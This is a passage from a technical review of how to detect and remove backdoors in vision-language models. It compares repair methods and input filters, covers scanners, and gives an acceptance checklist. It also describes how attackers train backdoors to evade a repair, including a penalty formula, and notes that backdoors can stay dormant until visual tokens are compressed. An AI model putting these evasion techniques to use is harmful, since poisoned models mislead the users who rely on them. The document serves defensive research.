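By the same measure, RACER's loss of 2.5 points would mean 250 fewer correct answers, and OrthoPurify's loss on LLaVA would mean 410 fewer. Masking loses fewer correct answers than RACER as long as the filter flags fewer than about 18% of clean queries, while blocking does so only below about 3.6%. For a clean model used for VQA, a filter that masks could therefore do less harm than a repair. PurMM doesn't have this advantage, because it removes tokens from every image. It lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2.2 and 2.7 points on two VQA datasets, about as much as RACER.

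Blocking has another drawback if the attacker wants the model to refuse, because the user gets no answer whether the backdoor works or the filter stops it. However, blocking is safer than masking when the trigger might be in the text.

### Attackers who know the defence

Yang and colleagues also tested OrthoPurify against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid it. OrthoPurify removes parts of the weight update that point more than 50° away from ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker added a penalty on such directions,

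$$\lambda\,\big\|\Delta W\,(I - V_{\text{pb}}V_{\text{pb}}^\top)\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the update and the columns of $V_{\text{pb}}$ are the main directions of a short clean training run. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. The table shows results for the patch attack on LLaVA captioning.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | ASR, no repair (%) | ASR, 50° threshold (%) | ASR, 30° threshold (%) | ASR, 20° threshold (%) |
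|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With the default threshold, even a mild penalty defeated the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° removed the backdoor in every case, and at $\lambda = 0.28$ the penalty was so strong that the backdoor hardly worked even before the repair. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot win, because the defender can always use the lowest threshold that preserves clean utility.

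However, at 20°, CIDEr fell by as much as 8.5 points in models whose backdoor had worked before repair. The tests on clean models used only the 50° threshold, so the harm to a clean model at 20° is unknown. A defender who follows this advice without knowing whether the model has a backdoor could lose more than the 4.1 points above.

A second adaptive attack was designed to spread the backdoor over more directions than OrthoPurify examines. It mostly failed, with an ASR of at most 7.6%, close to CleanSight's worst result against attacks adapted to it.

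A supplier who wants to evade a repair must prepare for it before releasing the weights, and the defender can later choose a method or threshold the supplier didn't expect. An attacker facing a filter can keep changing the input after deployment and, if the service returns ordinary answers, can see which attempts succeeded.

### Using both

Repair is the better main defence when the defender can change the weights. It adds no computation to later queries, and everyone who receives the repaired checkpoint benefits. RACER also works against text triggers, which most filters miss.

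Filtering is easier to undo than repair because it leaves the model unchanged. If a filter damages answers on some task, the defender can switch it off or raise its threshold. A filter can also keep a record of suspicious inputs, which repair cannot. If several flagged images have the same odd patch or lead to the same unexpected sentence, the defender may have found the trigger. They can then train the model on triggered images with correct answers, which was the most durable repair in Min and colleagues' work on classifiers.

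Wei and colleagues suggest that repair can complement filtering, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested the combination. On LLaVA with the Blended trigger, RACER left an ASR of 20.4% when the goal was inserted content, and CleanSight let through at most 2.7% of attacks. As a rough estimate, about 0.6% of attacks would get past both if the two failed independently.

Repair and filtering may not fail independently. A repair could leave a weak backdoor that draws less attention to the trigger, and CleanSight might then miss the trigger more often. The CleanSight figure also comes from attacks that replaced the whole answer, which are easier to detect than attacks that insert a phrase.

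A defender who uses both should repair the model first and then calibrate the filter, because the repair may change the attention patterns that the filter treats as normal. On 10,000 clean VQA queries, RACER followed by CleanSight with masking might lose about 260 correct answers, nearly all of them because of the repair. Adding a filter to a repaired model therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and the main objection to it is the 50% increase in response time.

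### Matching the defence to the situation

The table gives a first choice for common situations. "Internal" control of inference means the defender can read the model's attention and mask its tokens.

| Write access | Original weights | Clean examples | Control of inference | Likely trigger | Weights passed on | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, trusted | 64 or more | Any | Image | Yes or no | OrthoPurify, or PSR with 256 examples |
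| Yes | Yes, trusted | 100 or more | Any | Text or unknown | Yes or no | RACER |
| Yes | No | 100 or more | Any | Any | Yes or no | RACER |
| Yes | Yes, trusted | None | Any | Image | Yes or no | Reset the connector to its original weights |
| No | – | 200 | Internal | Image | No | CleanSight with masking |
| No | – | None | Internal | Small image patch | No | PurMM |
| No | – | A few, to set thresholds | Output probabilities | Image, in VQA | No | Trap on Text |
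| No | – | None | Inputs and answers only | Any that inserts an odd phrase | No | Check answers for improbable words |

In the first four rows, a defender who can also control the model's internals during inference can add CleanSight, especially if a successful attack would do serious harm. CleanSight needs 200 clean examples, so in the fourth row the defender would have to collect them first.

The likely trigger is the hardest entry to fill in, but comparing the model with its original weights can help. If the language model's files exactly match the public ones, a text trigger is unlikely, and OrthoPurify or PSR is a reasonable choice. If the files differ, RACER is safer, although its developers tested it on only three models and its settings may not suit others.

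Resetting the whole connector (the fourth row) is a last resort because it removes everything the connector learned in fine-tuning, along with any backdoor confined to it. A defender who can collect eight clean examples should consider OrthoPurify instead, since eight were enough in the tests on LLaVA captioning.

A filter does not protect later recipients of the weights, so someone who cannot repair a model should either not redistribute it or tell recipients that it may contain a backdoor.

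## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

After repairing a model, the defender still has to decide whether to use it. Without knowing the trigger, they can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), so they can only test the repair method on backdoors they planted themselves or scan the model for signs of an unknown backdoor.

### Planting known backdoors

A defender can use planted backdoors to choose RACER's settings and also to test any finished repair. To run the test, the defender plants a backdoor in a copy of the model, checks that it works reliably, repairs the copy with exactly the settings planned for the original, and measures the remaining ASR. If planted backdoors helped to choose the settings, the final test needs different backdoors, because otherwise it only shows that the repair removes the ones it was tuned on.

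The planted backdoors should differ in trigger, goal and poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in LLaVA at ten poisoning rates from 10% to 100%, and OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% every time. They did not try lower rates, but on classifiers, backdoors planted at lower rates were harder to remove. A defender should plant some backdoors using the fewest poisoned examples that still work.

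A failure in this test is more informative than a pass. A repair that works on only 55% of backdoors would still remove all five planted ones about one time in 20, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. This calculation treats the five as a random sample of the backdoors attackers use, which they aren't, because the defender can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

### Scanning for unknown backdoors

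Most scanners for language models search for text. BAIT, published in 2025, looks for the attacker's target instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts, starts each answer with the same token, and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence for every prompt. Poisoned training repeats the target many times, so the model tends to complete it once given the opening. BAIT can therefore try each of the 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary as the opening instead of searching every possible phrase. It is probably also less reliable when the target is a stock refusal, since clean chat models produce those too.

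*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger and target together, with 10 tokens for the trigger and 20 for the target. The scanner then adds the reconstructed trigger to harmless prompts and scores the model by the share of answers that contain the reconstructed target. Some of the test models had backdoors that need two phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. A scanner that searched only the user's message would probably miss those.

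Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its steps:

1. Extract text that the model may have memorised from its poisoned training examples.
2. Look for strings that recur in this text.
3. Rank the strings by how they affect the model's attention and output probabilities.

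According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, a real trigger draws the model's attention to itself and makes the output less random. Microsoft's scanner needs no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or target. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. When the attacker's goal was insecure code, which differs from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. It has no formal guarantee and mainly finds fixed triggers. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner doesn't repair models, so a user would usually have to discard a flagged model.

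Memorised text may not reveal much if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked this question second, between the number 13427 and a line of arithmetic, so a person reading the top results would still have had to recognise it as a clue.

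Text scanners can't recover an image trigger directly, because a multimodal model outputs only text and can't reproduce a memorised noise patch. The model might still leak the attacker's sentence, and a defender could then search for a patch that produces it, much as Neural Cleanse does for a label. None of these sources tests that idea.

### A scanner for multimodal models

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, compare the suspect model's attention with that of the official model it came from. The method needs 200 clean images and no trigger:

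1. Run both models on the images. In the first layer of the language model, take the attention that the latest token pays to each visual token, and scale the values $P_j$ so that they add up to 1.
2. Compute the Tsallis entropy, $H = 1 - \sum_j P_j^2$, and average it over the heads and the tokens of the answer. Attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four tokens gives 0.70, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives 0.06.
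3. Standardise these values with the official model's mean and standard deviation, and measure how far each one lies from the official model's median.
4. Compute the probability that a random image lies further from the median in the suspect model than in the official one. If the models behave alike, this is about 0.5. Flag the suspect model if it is 0.8 or more.

EntropyScan detected about 97% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones, all built from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Otter. The clean models had gone through the same fine-tuning without the poisoned data, so the scanner wasn't just detecting fine-tuning. A scan took less than five seconds on four GPUs.

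It was weaker when little of the data was poisoned. For an attack called Shadowcast, the average score was 0.77, just under the threshold, at poisoning rates of 0.14% and 0.28%. At those rates, the backdoors worked 16% and 22% of the time.

*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* also tested EntropyScan on the six image-trigger attacks common in repair studies. It reports detection scores of 0.99 for the patch and Blended, 0.89 for WaNet, 0.77 for ISSBA, 0.57 for VLOOD and 0.55 for TrojVLM. If these scores are on the same scale as the 0.8 threshold, three of the six backdoored models would be classified as clean, including a TrojVLM model whose backdoor worked on nearly every triggered image.

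Ge and colleagues did not run EntropyScan on repaired models. PSR and OrthoPurify move the connector back towards its original weights, which would probably make its attention look more like the official model's even if the backdoor remained. EntropyScan is therefore more useful before a repair, when it can help a defender decide whether to risk harming a possibly clean model by repairing it.

### What a measured 0% means

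An ASR of 0% means that no attack succeeded in the test, not that none ever will. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table applies this to the three main repair papers. The last column shows the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts if the true success rate were at the upper bound.

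| Paper's method | Triggered inputs per test | Upper bound after a measured 0% | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 250 | 1.2% | 70% |
| OrthoPurify | 512 | 0.6% | 44% |
| PSR (captioning) | 5,000 | 0.06% | 6% |

Small differences between papers' results can come from the number of images tested. On Qwen3-VL captioning, the TrojVLM attack still worked on 16 of 5,000 images (0.32%) after PSR. If Liu and colleagues had tested only 250 images, they would have had about a 45% chance of reporting 0%.

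Testing more images on one backdoor reduces the uncertainty only about that backdoor. OrthoPurify scored 0% in all 24 of its main settings. If those settings were a random sample of backdoors, the same formula with $n = 24$ would give an upper bound of 12% on the share of backdoors it fails on. But they aren't a random sample, because they reuse the same six attacks. A defender with time for 5,000 tests would usually learn more by testing ten backdoors with 500 images each than by testing one with 5,000.

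### Attacks that change their wording

Yang et al. and Liu et al. count an attack as successful if the answer contains the phrase "you have been hacked lol". A repaired model would therefore have a 0% attack success rate even if it wrote "you've been hacked" or called a motorcycle a truck whenever the trigger appeared.

One of Yang and colleagues' tests illustrates how much a single phrase can miss. They trained a backdoor that answered each triggered image with one of three phrases. Before repair, the phrases appeared in 20.5%, 40.6% and 38.8% of the answers, and at least one of them appeared in 99.8%. A tester who knew only the first phrase would have missed about four fifths of the successful attacks. (OrthoPurify reduced all three to 0%.)

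A defender who has planted a backdoor can check whether a repair removed it by asking the same questions with and without the trigger and comparing accuracy. If the repaired model answers 70% of questions correctly on ordinary images but only 40% on the same images with the trigger, the trigger still affects the model, even if the attacker's phrase never appears. A trigger patch can also lower accuracy by covering something important in the picture, so the defender should measure the drop in a model without the planted backdoor too.

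The PurMM tests measured performance on triggered images, but the three repair papers measured utility only on clean ones. For refusal backdoors, a person or a second model should count every refusal, whatever its wording.

### What the utility scores miss

CIDEr partly measures caption style, so a gain after repair can be misleading. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a clean LLaVA, its CIDEr score rose by 14 points, but its accuracy on visual question answering (VQA) rose by only 0.8 points.

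Style probably also explains much of the gap between the Qwen3-VL-8B captioning models with a patch backdoor, which scored about 71 in Yang and colleagues' tests and 128 in Liu and colleagues' tests before repair. The two teams' VQA models with the same kind of backdoor had much closer scores, 84.2% for Yang and colleagues' model and 81.0% for Liu and colleagues'.

A defender can check for this effect by comparing average caption length before and after repair. If the captions became shorter and CIDEr rose, the gain may be mostly stylistic. The defender can also ask the model factual questions about the same images.

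VQA accuracy is easier to interpret, but small tests are noisy. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way with 300 questions and just under three with 1,000.

All three papers measured utility with short captions and short answers about photographs. They did not test whether a repaired model can still read documents and charts, compare several images, follow a long conversation, answer in other languages, or refuse harmful requests. They also left out text-only tasks and written reasoning.

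None of the papers repaired a model larger than 13B, and results can change with size. On Qwen3-VL-4B with a patch backdoor, OrthoPurify lowered CIDEr from 62.6 to 55.0, a bigger drop than on any of the 8B captioning models.

### Attackers who expect the repair

Planted backdoors usually come from standard attacks, but a supplier may have trained a backdoor to survive a particular repair. One such attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91% to 96% in several models after repair with OrthoPurify at its default threshold of 50°. Lowering the threshold to 20° removed the backdoor.

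Clean utility was not a reliable guide to the right threshold. In one of these models, CIDEr was 122.9 after repair at 50° and 116.2 at 20°, so a defender who chose the threshold with the higher score would have kept a backdoor that worked 95% of the time. In another model, the score was higher at 20° than at 50°.

PSR did better against its own adaptive attackers. Liu and colleagues tested three of them, each with four kinds of trigger, on Qwen3-VL captioning. Before repair, the ASR was between 79% and nearly 100%. Afterwards it was 0% in eight of the twelve cases and at most 2.9% in the other four, while CIDEr stayed between 124 and 128.

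Attacks designed with knowledge of PSR mostly succeeded less often against it than the standard versions of the same attacks, which had success rates between 0.04% and 1.7%. PSR may be hard to evade, or the attacks designed to evade it may have been weak. A test by another group would help settle this.

Wei and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on RACER but did not run any. They argue that an attacker would have to hide the disturbance in the model's internal vectors while keeping the backdoor working, which adds a constraint to the training. But the attacker who beat OrthoPurify's default setting also trained under an added constraint, so this argument can't replace a test.

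*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) found that a backdoor can stay dormant until the deployed system compresses the visual tokens.

### A checklist for accepting a repaired model

1. Before looking at any results, decide how much ASR on planted backdoors is acceptable, and how much performance each task can lose.
2. Set up the model exactly as it will run in service, with the same image resolution, numerical precision and token compression. Use this set-up for every later step.
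3. Scan the received model before repairing it. If a scanner reconstructs a working trigger, add that trigger to the tests below. If it finds nothing, continue anyway.
4. Repair the model with the strictest settings that keep the loss on each task within the limit. For OrthoPurify this means a lower angle threshold, and for PSR a larger share of channels. Test text-only requests and harmful requests as well as images, with at least 1,000 questions for the main task. If even the mildest settings cost too much, reject the repair.
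5. Plant new backdoors in copies of the received model. Include a patch, a whole-image trigger, a rare word and a combined trigger, and give each one both inserted content and refusal as goals. Check that all eight backdoors work.
6. Repair the copies with the settings from step 4, and test each on at least 500 triggered inputs. For the combined trigger, test each half alone and then both together. If any ASR is over the limit, reject the repair.
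7. Compare the repaired copies' accuracy with and without the trigger, and read a sample of the triggered answers. If the trigger lowers accuracy clearly more than it does in a model without that backdoor, reject the repair.
8. If the repair passes every test, accept the model for the tasks and set-up tested. Repeat the checks after any further fine-tuning, because a few poisoned examples may be enough to bring a backdoor back.
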